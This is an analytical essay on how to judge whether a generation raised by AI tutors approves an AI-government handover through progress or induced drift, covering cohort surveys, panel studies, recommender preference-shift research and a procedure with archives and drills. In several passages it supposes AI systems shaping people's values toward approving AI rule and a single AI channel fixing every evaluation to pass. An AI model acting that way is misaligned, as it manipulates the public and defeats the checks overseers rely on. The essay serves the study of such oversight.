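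National restrictions have the advantage that individual families don't opt into them. Since December 2025, for example, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. But a country whose voters want such a law may already be warier of technology than its neighbours. Instead of comparing countries, the judge could compare Australians who turned 16 just before the ban with those a year or two younger.

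However, the ban restricts only one part of what AI does. A child without a social media account sees fewer personalised feeds but can still have an AI tutor and read AI-written news. At best, the comparison would show the effects of a childhood with fewer recommendations, and only for children who obey the law. The ban also ends for each child at 16, just when many people start to think about politics. An age limit on chatbots would come closer to the handover case but would have the same problem.

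Communities that avoid modern technology could go without AI for much longer. The Old Order Amish in the United States already restrict many technologies, and some of their communities might keep AI out of childhood for generations. They also have fewer ties to the rest of the country, so less of AI's influence should reach them through other people.

But their members differ from other Americans in religion, schooling and much else. If 5% of them supported the handover, compared with 45% of other people, most of that gap might have existed without AI. Measuring the change over time would not fully solve this. The subtraction in the tutor example assumes that both groups react equally to events such as the corruption scandal, and people who rarely follow the news may barely hear of it. Young Amish people also choose whether to be baptised. Those who leave are perhaps the ones most drawn to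 technology, so the adults who remain would look more opposed to AI than the full group who grew up there.

### People who grew up before AI

The largest comparison group is the grandmother's generation. Its members grew up without AI tutors and chatbots because of when they were born, not by choice. The group will also last a fairly long time. Someone who was 18 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 will turn 90 in 2094. By then few members of the group will be left, the survivors will be healthier and probably richer than average, and all of them will have lived with AI as adults. A judge who wants people raised without recommender systems will need an older group, whose members will die sooner.

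The difficulty is that old people differ from young people in more than how they grew up. Three things can produce a gap between generations:

- age, such as a growing dislike of risk as people get older
- period, meaning events that affect everyone alive at the time, such as a scandal
- birth cohort, meaning what people born at the same time experienced when they were young

Only a cohort effect would show that Mira's childhood made the difference. A judge can't separate the three effects by arithmetic alone. Suppose two surveys find the following support for AI government.

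| | Survey in 2040 | Survey in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 60 | 10% | 30% |
| People aged 30 | 30% | 50% |

Two explanations fit all four figures exactly. One is that each generation is 20 points more favourable than the one born thirty years before it, and nobody changes as they get older. The other is that upbringing makes no difference, but thirty years of ageing lowers everyone's support by 20 points and events between 2040 and 2070 raise it by 20 points. Under either explanation, people born in 2010 stay at 30%, either because nothing moved them or because the effects of ageing and events cancelled out.

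Asking more people of more ages wouldn't help. Suppose support is *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year, plus a constant. Birth year always equals survey year minus age, so we can add any number to both *a* and *c*, subtract it from *p*, and get the same prediction for everyone.

A sudden break between birth years is easier to interpret than a steady trend. If support jumps between people born in 2034 and those born in 2035, and the jump stays there in every later survey, neither ageing nor events would easily explain it. The judge could then check whether AI tutors reached the schools just in time for the younger group. If tutors spread gradually, there may be no jump.

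### How much adults change

Panel data, collected by asking the same people the same questions several times, can make some explanations more plausible than others. They can't settle which explanation is right by themselves, because everyone in a panel gets a year older every year. But ageing and events are unlikely to cancel out exactly in each person, so if they were shaping people's views, we would expect some people to become lastingly more favourable to AI government and others lastingly less so. If hardly anyone's views change permanently, a difference in upbringing becomes the more likely explanation.

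*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how often adults make lasting changes in their views. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many supporters had changed their minds, or many had died and been replaced by younger people with other views.

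To distinguish the two processes, the researchers used people who had answered the survey three times, about two years apart. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with some statement at 2 and then at 4. If she has actively updated her view, 4 is her new starting point and the best guess for her third answer. If her view is settled and her answers merely vary around it, both earlier answers are equally informative, so the best guess is their average, 3. In symbols, the predicted third answer depends on φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer). A φ near 1 suggests updating, and a φ near 0.5 suggests a settled view.

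Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from panels between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the rest showed only weak signs, with attitudes to gay rights among the exceptions. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour, such as going to church, than in private attitudes.

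A second method gave even stronger results. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same questions separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views were the better explanation for 71% of the sets and updating for 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Updating was the better explanation in all three panels for only three questions, which were about reading newspapers, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should last.

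These results suggest that the grandmother's generation will keep much of its early outlook, which makes it more useful for comparison. But each panel covered only about four years. If 1% of people permanently changed their minds each year, about 4% would have done so after four years, which a survey could easily miss, but about a third would have after forty. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that studies of longer panels have found changes in attitudes after major life transitions. It uses six long-running panels to develop an account in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still change.

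Vaisey and Kiley accept that unusual circumstances can permanently change adults' views. Reunification seems to have done this to many East Germans, and the spread of AI might do it too. The American panels ended in 2014, before anyone could talk to a modern chatbot. Even if adults' views are settled, panels of adults can't show how they were formed.

### Answers that change on their own

People sometimes give different answers to the same moral question even when nothing has influenced them in between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years they stood to gain, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. Each session contained 60 choices, six of which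 appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more balanced. The handover involves a hard trade-off between self-rule and good government, so we should expect some inconsistency there too.

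If someone opposed the handover in March and supports it in April, the judge therefore shouldn't assume that anything changed her mind. Random changes like this won't create a gap between towns with and without tutors if they are equally common in both, but they can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose that 45% of people in towns with tutors and 30% in towns without them really support the handover.

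| Share of answers that are the opposite of the person's usual view | First group's measured support | Second group's measured support | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| One in ten | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| One in five | 47% | 38% | 9 points |

The judge can correct for this by asking some people the same question several times over a few weeks and estimating how often their answers flip.

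Not every change in the kidney study was random, though, since some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or worked out what mattered most to them. A shortcut from tiredness would be noise, but working out what mattered could be a small piece of moral learning, and we can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

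The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients. Of the 1,410 people who took part at first, those who kept coming back and passed the attention checks may give steadier answers than the rest. People might also give steadier answers about the handover, which would affect their own lives, than about kidneys for strangers.

### Simulating the missing people

Where no comparable people exist, researchers can try to simulate them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a four-step method for doing this before a company releases a new recommender system.

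1. Collect records of what existing recommenders offered people and what those people chose.
2. Train a model on the records to infer how people's preferences change and to predict their next choices.
3. Use the model to simulate how the same people would change with the new recommender.
4. Compare the result with a baseline of changes that seem safe.

The last step raises the old question of what to compare with. One baseline is the preferences people started with, but this treats every change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues also wanted to know how people's preferences would develop naturally. Ideally, this would mean how people would change if they could see and understand everything available and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so they used a recommender that picks items at random instead. In their later story about Bob and the conspiracy theories, they could simply label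 his original state of mind "natural".

The tests of the method used simulated users, because nobody can check the true preferences of real people. One recommender was designed to please users at each step, and another to maximise their engagement over the long term. A third was also designed for the long term, but it was rewarded in training for recommendations that would appeal to users under both baselines. Higher scores in the table mean the recommendations suit the preferences in the left-hand column better.

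| Whose preferences count | Step by step | Long term | Long term with baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users as they became with that recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would have become with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender did best on engagement, the usual measure (first row), but it did so by moving users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Without its influence, the same users would have found little value in its recommendations. The third recommender had somewhat lower engagement but stayed much closer to both baselines. This held even when the researchers trained it only on simulated people from their learned model, without access to the "true" users.

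A similar simulation might one day estimate how Mira would have turned out with a different tutor, but much work remains. Carroll and colleagues designed their test so that the long-term recommender would do better by changing people. By "preferences" they mean what someone would like to pick at the moment, which is quite different from a conviction about self-rule. Their model also has to predict how people react to recommendations that never occurred in the records. They are hopeful that it can if the records come from many different recommenders. Records of children who all had similar AI tutors would provide little evidence for predicting a childhood with a human tutor.

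The random baseline isn't neutral either. Even in the simulation, users' preferences drifted under random recommendations, and in a different direction than under the ordinary recommenders. For real people, a random selection would depend on what was available. If AI systems had written most of the articles, most of the randomly selected ones would be theirs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will also flag some harmless changes. A recommender that introduced someone to a good argument she would never have found at random might look as suspicious as one that manipulated her.

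### What finding a cause would show

Even if a judge overcame all of these problems and established that AI tutors raised support for the handover from 25% to 45%, she still wouldn't know whether they had changed Mira's mind. If the tutors turned nobody against the handover, 20 of every 45 supporters support it because of them, and the other 25 would have supported it anyway. Mira could belong to either group. If the tutors did turn some people against it, they must have won over more than 20 in every 100 people to produce the same rise.

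The judge wouldn't have found that the change was induced drift either, since good mathematics lessons also have a large effect on what children believe. She would still need the transmission test, because comparing children with and without tutors doesn't show what the tutors would have taught if AI government had been a bad idea.

If the effect had been zero, the tutors would not seem responsible for the views of Mira's generation, but those views could still be wrong. Human teachers might have passed on the same enthusiasm after picking it up from a fashionable book. Mira's approval could then be drift even though AI made no difference to it.

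The grandmother's teachers and newspapers shaped her values too. If hardly anyone with her kind of upbringing supports the handover, we know that growing up with AI instead changed people's minds. But the old upbringing may have kept earlier generations from seeing a good case for AI government.

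## What the tests can show once AI carries nearly all information

Each of the five tests depends on something that AI has not shaped, such as a human teacher, a living opponent or an honest record. These become scarcer as AI systems write, select or summarise more of what people read, hear and learn. That share, called mediation, is far lower today than in Mira's childhood.

### How far mediation has gone

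Nobody has measured mediation as a whole, but surveys cover parts of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, and 13% got news from chatbots. About three quarters of people aged 65 and over never used a chatbot.

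Teenagers use chatbots more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and about a fifth used them for news. One in ten did most or all of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% had never used one for schoolwork. In a RAND Corporation survey reported in MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026), the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December.

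Chatbots are still a minor source of news. A survey discussed in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up three percentage points from a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source.

Schools could change faster, because a government can adopt AI tutors for a whole country at once. xAI (2025) announced that it would bring tutoring by its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years. Natasha Singer (2026), a New York Times journalist, describes similar agreements between Microsoft and the United Arab Emirates, and between OpenAI and a company in Kazakhstan.

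AI systems also write a growing part of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from a public archive. After correcting for errors by AI-detection software, they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, it would pass 90% in late 2034, though the rate may change.

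People probably meet less AI-written text on the web than the 24% estimate suggests, because it counts rarely visited pages as much as popular ones. On the most central sites, which many other important sites link to, the share was 11.6%, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones. But the estimate leaves out conversations with chatbots, and none of these figures accounts for recommender systems, which already select much of what people see.

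So far, heavy use of AI has not reliably made young people approve of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society. Teenagers were slightly more hopeful than worried (31% to 26%). But none of these people had an AI tutor before they could read, so the findings may not apply to a generation that does.

### Three ways a test can fail

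Suppose a judge wants to know whether the makers of Mira's tutor would have made it teach the opposite if trials of AI government had gone badly. Three things could prevent the judge from finding out.

- *No definite answer.* The tutor may have learned its civics from text by earlier AI systems, which had learned from still earlier ones. If nobody ever decided what the tutor should teach, there may be no fact about what "the makers" would have decided.
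- *No evidence.* The makers did decide, but they have since deleted the drafts and test results that would show why.
- *No independent judge.* The drafts survive, but the judge learned from the same tutor what a fair civics course looks like, so she finds nothing odd in them.

These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one has occurred. A vague question needs a more precise description, which more records won't provide. Missing evidence is a reason to start archiving early. If AI has shaped the judge, even an excellent archive won't help until a different judge reads it.

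| Test | What it needs | What fails as mediation nears total | What people would have to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to reasons | Knowledge of how the influence came to favour one side, and of the arguments it left out | Evidence about the choice of side, then an independent judge of the arguments | Copies of the tutors, their training text and their makers' records |
| Idealized reflection | A stated kind of reflection, and some way to approximate it | Evidence, because no assembly can get independent material | Groups that can deliberate without AI-selected material |
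| Contact with alternatives | People who hold the old values, and listeners who might trust them | Evidence, as those people die, and independent judgement among the listeners | Believers' own best case, and places that still practise self-rule |
| Reversibility | A power to repeal, and people able to govern | Mainly an independent judge of whether going back would be an improvement | Repeal powers, trained officials and regular drills |
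| Comparison with people raised without AI | A described childhood, and people who had it | Evidence first, and a definite answer later | Surveys from before the tutors arrived, and schools without them |

AI could make the test for responsiveness to reasons easier in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of an AI tutor, so that people can test decades later what it would have taught if the evidence had been different, which nobody can do with a schoolteacher from the 1950s. A judge could give the copy invented audits in which AI governments lied to their citizens, and see whether its civics lessons changed. If it kept praising AI government whatever the audits showed, the judge would have much less reason to think that Mira's approval came from good reasons.

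This would work only if someone kept the copy and let outsiders use it. It also wouldn't show where the tutor's views came from. Visokay and colleagues point out that developers train language models largely on data from the web, so earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of later ones. After several generations of models, a judge might find no point at which a person had weighed the case for AI government.

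Testing Mira herself is harder still. Someone has to choose which objections to put to her and judge her answers. If the examiner had the same tutor, a bad answer that seems natural to both of them will pass.

Asking pupils how much they liked their tutors would not reveal the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They suggest that what users like at the time may conflict with what is good for them later, but the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer.

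The test of contact with alternatives remains meaningful as long as someone can describe the old values, but the people who hold them will die. An American who was 65 in 2026 and had never used a chatbot would be 99 in 2060. Recordings will last longer, but Mira may find them only through an AI system that selects and introduces them.

She might also ask her assistant whether her grandmother's side can be trusted. The Reuters Institute found that about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess news sources. This use ranked higher in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free or people trust it less. A chatbot may well be a better guide there than the local press. But if one system both carries the news and rates its rivals, those rivals are no longer much of a check on it.

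Reversibility remains testable longest, because parts of it don't depend on anyone's values. If human officials run a court for a month, even an auditor with badly distorted values can count the cases they clear. But judging whether a return to human rule would be an improvement requires someone who can still see the point of the old arrangement. Checks like the case count therefore stay reliable longest, but they provide the least evidence about whether Mira's values are better.

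### Whether idealized reflection stays well defined

The question of how many sparrows were in Paris at noon on a particular day in 1400 has a definite answer that nobody will ever discover. The same could be true of the question of what Mira would think after ideal reflection.

Ideal reflection is a hypothetical in which people have full information, whatever information AI systems actually give them. So if a judge has specified whose values to start from, what those people would learn and how they would reason, AI systems' control over the actual news does not make the question less definite. But it leaves her no way to approximate the answer. A citizens' assembly in Mira's time would hear from experts who had learned from the same AI systems as its members, and the briefing papers might come from those systems too.

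Some versions of the question have no single answer, even without AI mediation, because different kinds of reflection lead to different conclusions. Archives won't change that. But mediation could make the answer indefinite in another way if the judge tries to remove the tutors' influence by starting from Mira as she was before the tutoring. She was then a small child with no political views, so the answer would depend almost entirely on what we imagined teaching her next. This is less of a problem for the grandmother, who had adult views before she first used a chatbot.

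A definite answer can also be useless. Suppose the judge lets people reflect in whatever way they think best, and the tutors have taught Mira that careful thinking means consulting an AI system. Her conclusion would then be clear and easy to find out, but it would only repeat the system's advice. To avoid this, the judge could use a kind of reflection that both generations accepted before AI tutors spread. This isn't neutral, because it gives people living now some control over what counts as good thinking, but they would at least have to state their choice openly.

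### Whether the comparison without AI loses its meaning

At some point nobody will be growing up without AI, so we will no longer be able to collect data on people who are. We can still ask what AI did to people's values, just as we can ask what a heat wave did although nobody could have stopped it.

"The effect of growing up with AI" will become less exact in meaning as more of the world comes to depend on AI. In 2026, we can imagine a child without a chatbot and leave her parents, her doctor and the local buses as they are. If AI systems run the hospitals, farms and buses in 2070, we will have to imagine a child without AI in a different economy, with different jobs and perhaps a shorter life. Many imaginary worlds fit that description, and support for the handover would vary between them. If it ranged from 5% to 80%, a judge would learn almost nothing from an estimate of the effect.

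It is also hard to say what someone who had never heard of AI would think of AI government. A useful comparison group would be people who were not brought up by AI systems but know them by their reputation and results, roughly as most people know surgeons.

The narrower comparison with pupils who have human tutors should stay informative for longer, because the two groups can live in otherwise similar conditions. Researchers may be able to study something close to this in El Salvador if some schools get Grok well before others. They would have to survey pupils' values before Grok arrives, because they couldn't collect those answers afterwards.

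### Why passing every test may mean little

Suppose Mira's generation passes all five tests. That sounds conclusive, and it would be strong evidence if the tests were independent of one another.

Suppose a generation passes each test with probability 0.9 if its values changed through progress and 0.3 if they changed through induced drift. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we treat progress and drift as the only possibilities.) The chance of five passes is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, under progress and 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, under drift. Five passes favour progress by 243 to 1.

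Now suppose that one AI system prepares the assembly's briefing papers, introduces the grandmother's recordings, searches the makers' archive and analyses the surveys. If it induced the approval, it may also be able to make every test come out in favour. Call the chance of this *c*. The ratio becomes

0.9⁵ / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3⁵).

If *c* is 10%, the ratio falls from 243 to about 6. A judge who began with even odds would be about 85% confident that the change was progress, compared with more than 99% before. If *c* is 50%, the ratio is about 1.2, which leaves her close to even odds.

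More tests of the same kind don't help. With *c* at 10%, ten passes out of ten favour progress by only 3.5 to 1, which is weaker evidence than five out of five, because even real progress would probably fail at least one of the ten. Four passes and one failure favour progress by about 13 to 1, which is better than a perfect score, because in this model the shared channel makes every test pass, so a failure shows that it wasn't at work. A subtler channel might let an occasional test fail, and then a failure would be weaker evidence against it.

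It helps much more to run some of the tests in ways the shared channel cannot affect.

| Chance that a shared channel can fix the results under drift | No test outside its reach | One test outside | Two tests outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 | 243 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| 10% | 6 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 53 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

A survey that human interviewers carried out on paper in 2026 could be one such test, as long as nobody has altered it since.

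### Approval that the approved power produced

The shared channel is most troubling when it belongs to the power that people are judging. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed his critical theory principle for cases like this. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) explains that, for Williams, political rule differs from tyranny because it offers every subject an acceptable justification of its power. But a state might indoctrinate people into accepting its justification. Under the principle, their acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify.

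Williams imagines people who believe that their society is just because their instructors taught them so. Their trust in the instructors depends on that same belief. He asks what would happen if the worst-off began to wonder whether they could assess the instructors independently. If they learned that someone's power was the only reason they held the belief, they would have no reason to go on holding it. Williams offered this as a way to detect errors, not as a theory of moral truth, so the society might still be just.

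The principle applies to Mira's grandchildren because an AI government will run their schools, and those schools will teach them to approve of it. Mira's own vote is a harder case, because the AI systems did not yet govern when they taught her. If one company built her tutor and a rival would supply the AI government, the power she approves of didn't produce her approval, unless both systems had learned the same views from the same training text.

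Nobody threatened Mira, either. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes how Williams went beyond mere acceptance by asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Mira would probably say yes, so this question alone would not reveal anything wrong.

Whether the principle covers Mira depends partly on what counts as coercion. Aytac notes that even indoctrination in schools rests on threats, since a state can take children from parents who refuse to send them. If the law required Mira to attend a school that used the tutor, her lessons involved some coercion. If she chose to use the app at home, they involved none in the narrow sense of violence, threats or prohibitive costs. Williams also allowed for a broader sense, in which institutions can coerce people by limiting their opportunities without anyone intending it.

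Aytac thinks the principle already excludes too much. People may accept a state's justification because the state's treatment of some other group has become part of their identity. Their reasoning is circular, but he argues that this is not domination, because the state has not coerced them. He wants to revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that depends on domination, including its subtle forms.

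We can accept this criticism and still use the principle here. Aytac asks when a state is legitimate, while the judge asks how much she can learn about the handover from Mira's approval. Circular approval is poor evidence even if nobody coerced Mira. So the principle, as a rule about evidence, also applies to influence without coercion. This doesn't imply that a government is a tyranny if people approve of it for bad reasons.

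Williams's wording also concerns beliefs caused solely by power. Mira may have read court records about corruption that no AI system selected, and her approval should count as evidence to the extent that it rests on those records.

Other critics doubt that Williams succeeded in keeping moral assumptions out of his theory. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall, 2015) defends him against charges that he quietly relies on moral claims and has an unrealistic, moralised idea of political rule. If the critics are right, the grandmother can't present the principle as neutral between her and Mira. It would still help connect the question of why people assent to power with the question of whether they have reason to, which scholars have largely kept apart, according to *Critical Responsiveness*.

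### Whether AI differs from parents, churches and newspapers

Every generation has learned its values from people with power over it. Parents teach children to obey their parents, churches have taught that churches have authority, and newspapers have told readers that they need newspapers. The grandmother learned to love democracy in a democracy's schools. If we dismissed people's approval of something whenever that thing had helped to produce it, hardly anyone's approval of anything would count.

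The best reply is that she had many partly independent sources. A standard formula shows how the number of sources and their independence together affect accuracy. Suppose a child forms her view by averaging *n* equally reliable sources, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Her view is then as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) fully independent sources.

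| Correlation between the errors of any two sources | What 100 sources are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent sources |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

If the errors of a thousand sources had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the sources would together be worth only about two independent ones. Readers would therefore learn little more from a thousand AI-written newspapers than from two if the newspapers all tended to make the same mistakes.

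The formula applies to the past as well. A village with one church and no printed books had something close to a single source. The grandmother's teachers, neighbours and newspapers must have shared many errors, so her upbringing was equivalent to far fewer independent sources than she might think. The reply gives us a reason to discount anyone's approval, not only that of people taught by AI, when their sources were few or closely related. We would discount Mira's more heavily if a handful of systems taught her generation.

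Mira could answer that one honest source is better than a hundred dishonest ones. An AI tutor trained to present every side fairly might well mislead children less than a parish priest whose job depended on the bishop. She may be right, but someone would have to check that the tutor was fair, using sources that did not depend on it.

### How alike different models are

Mediation would do much less damage if pupils learned from many AI systems that disagreed. To look for such variety, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while pairs picked at random from all the answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.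 Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

Random pairs are a weak comparison, though. Two people who both describe a phone case will sound more alike than one who describes a phone case and one who writes a motto, however original each person is. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as giving only a sense of the scale, not as a matched baseline.

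In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison, using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% already scored above 0.8, a level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

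They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the rest contained many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither team gave the same requests to a matched group of people, and perhaps most people would choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an artificial hivemind, but leave open whether there is one.

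Their results give some reason for hope, because changing the prompt alone reliably made the answers more varied. A developer could instruct an AI tutor to offer rival views. But a pupil who doesn't know she is missing anything won't ask for them, and the developer would still choose which ones she hears.

The correlation in the formula measures shared errors, so these similarity scores can't be used for it. Two models can make the same mistake in different words, or give the same answer because it is correct. For the handover, researchers should ask many models and a matched group of people about self-rule and AI government. Some questions should have known answers, such as how often particular governments have been caught taking bribes, so that researchers can count how often the models get the same ones wrong.

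Even if the models were very different, a pupil might use only one of them. El Salvador's plan relies on Grok, while Kazakhstan's agreement provides a version of ChatGPT. If every country chose a different supplier, children within each country would encounter little variety, but judges in one country could check the conclusions of judges in another.

### A procedure for judging the handover

Nobody in 2026 can settle whether a vote in the 2040s will be a mistake. But people can now collect evidence that will be impossible to collect later. They should record:

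- the political values of people of all ages, with separate questions about the facts and about how much AI they use, starting with children whose schools have no AI tutors yet and returning to the same people for decades
- working copies of AI tutors, with their instructions, their training text and the papers of the people who designed them
- the best case for human rule in its supporters' own words, and dated collections of text from before AI systems wrote much of it
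- how well human officials run courts and tax offices without AI, from a drill every year
- what each side would accept as evidence that it was wrong, before anyone knows the results

Old text can be useful in ways its writers never expected. Qiu and colleagues, for example, used it to model the values of past centuries. Libraries in several countries should hold the records, some of them on paper. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

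The judge should begin with reversibility, because reading the law and running a drill take few resources and will show how much harm a mistake would do. The comparison with children who have no AI tutors comes next, since those children may soon be hard to find. Meetings between the generations should follow while the grandmother's generation can still take part. The test for responsiveness to reasons can wait longer if the archive is safe, because a stored tutor won't change. An assembly that approximates idealized reflection should come last, so that its members can consider all the other results. Human staff should run at least two of the tests from start to finish without AI.

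The panel that assesses the results should draw half its members from each generation and include some people who use little AI. It should exclude anyone whose employer would supply the AI government and any official who would lose a job because of it. Several panels should work separately, in countries whose schools use different AI systems. AI systems could check the panels' arithmetic but should not select or summarise the evidence.

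The panels should publish what they found and how each half voted, and leave the decision to the public. They should not have to be unanimous, because a unanimity rule would let any one member block a reform.

Some results will conflict, and others will be missing. A test that nobody could run does not count as a pass, whatever the reason. If Mira's generation fails the test for responsiveness to reasons, voters should ignore its approval and consider the arguments for the handover directly. If the new values do well on everything except reversibility, voters can change the plan rather than reject the values. For example, AI systems might govern a few towns for ten years under a law that lapses unless voters renew it, while human officials elsewhere keep their skills. Five passes that all depended on one AI system should count for very little until someone has repeated at least one of the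 tests without that system.

Delaying a good handover loses the good it would have done in the meantime. Suppose a good handover would do one unit of good a year, and a bad one would do one unit of harm a year for 200 years because nobody could undo it. A ten-year trial that reliably revealed which kind it was would lose 10 units of good if the handover was good and prevent 200 units of harm if it was bad. The trial is then worth holding if the chance of a bad handover is above 10 in 210, or about 5%.

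A judge who started with even odds of drift, saw five passes, and allowed a 10% chance that a shared channel could have produced all five would still think drift about 15% likely. Drift does not always lead to a bad decision. If it did so half the time, the chance of a mistake would be about 7%, which would narrowly justify the trial.
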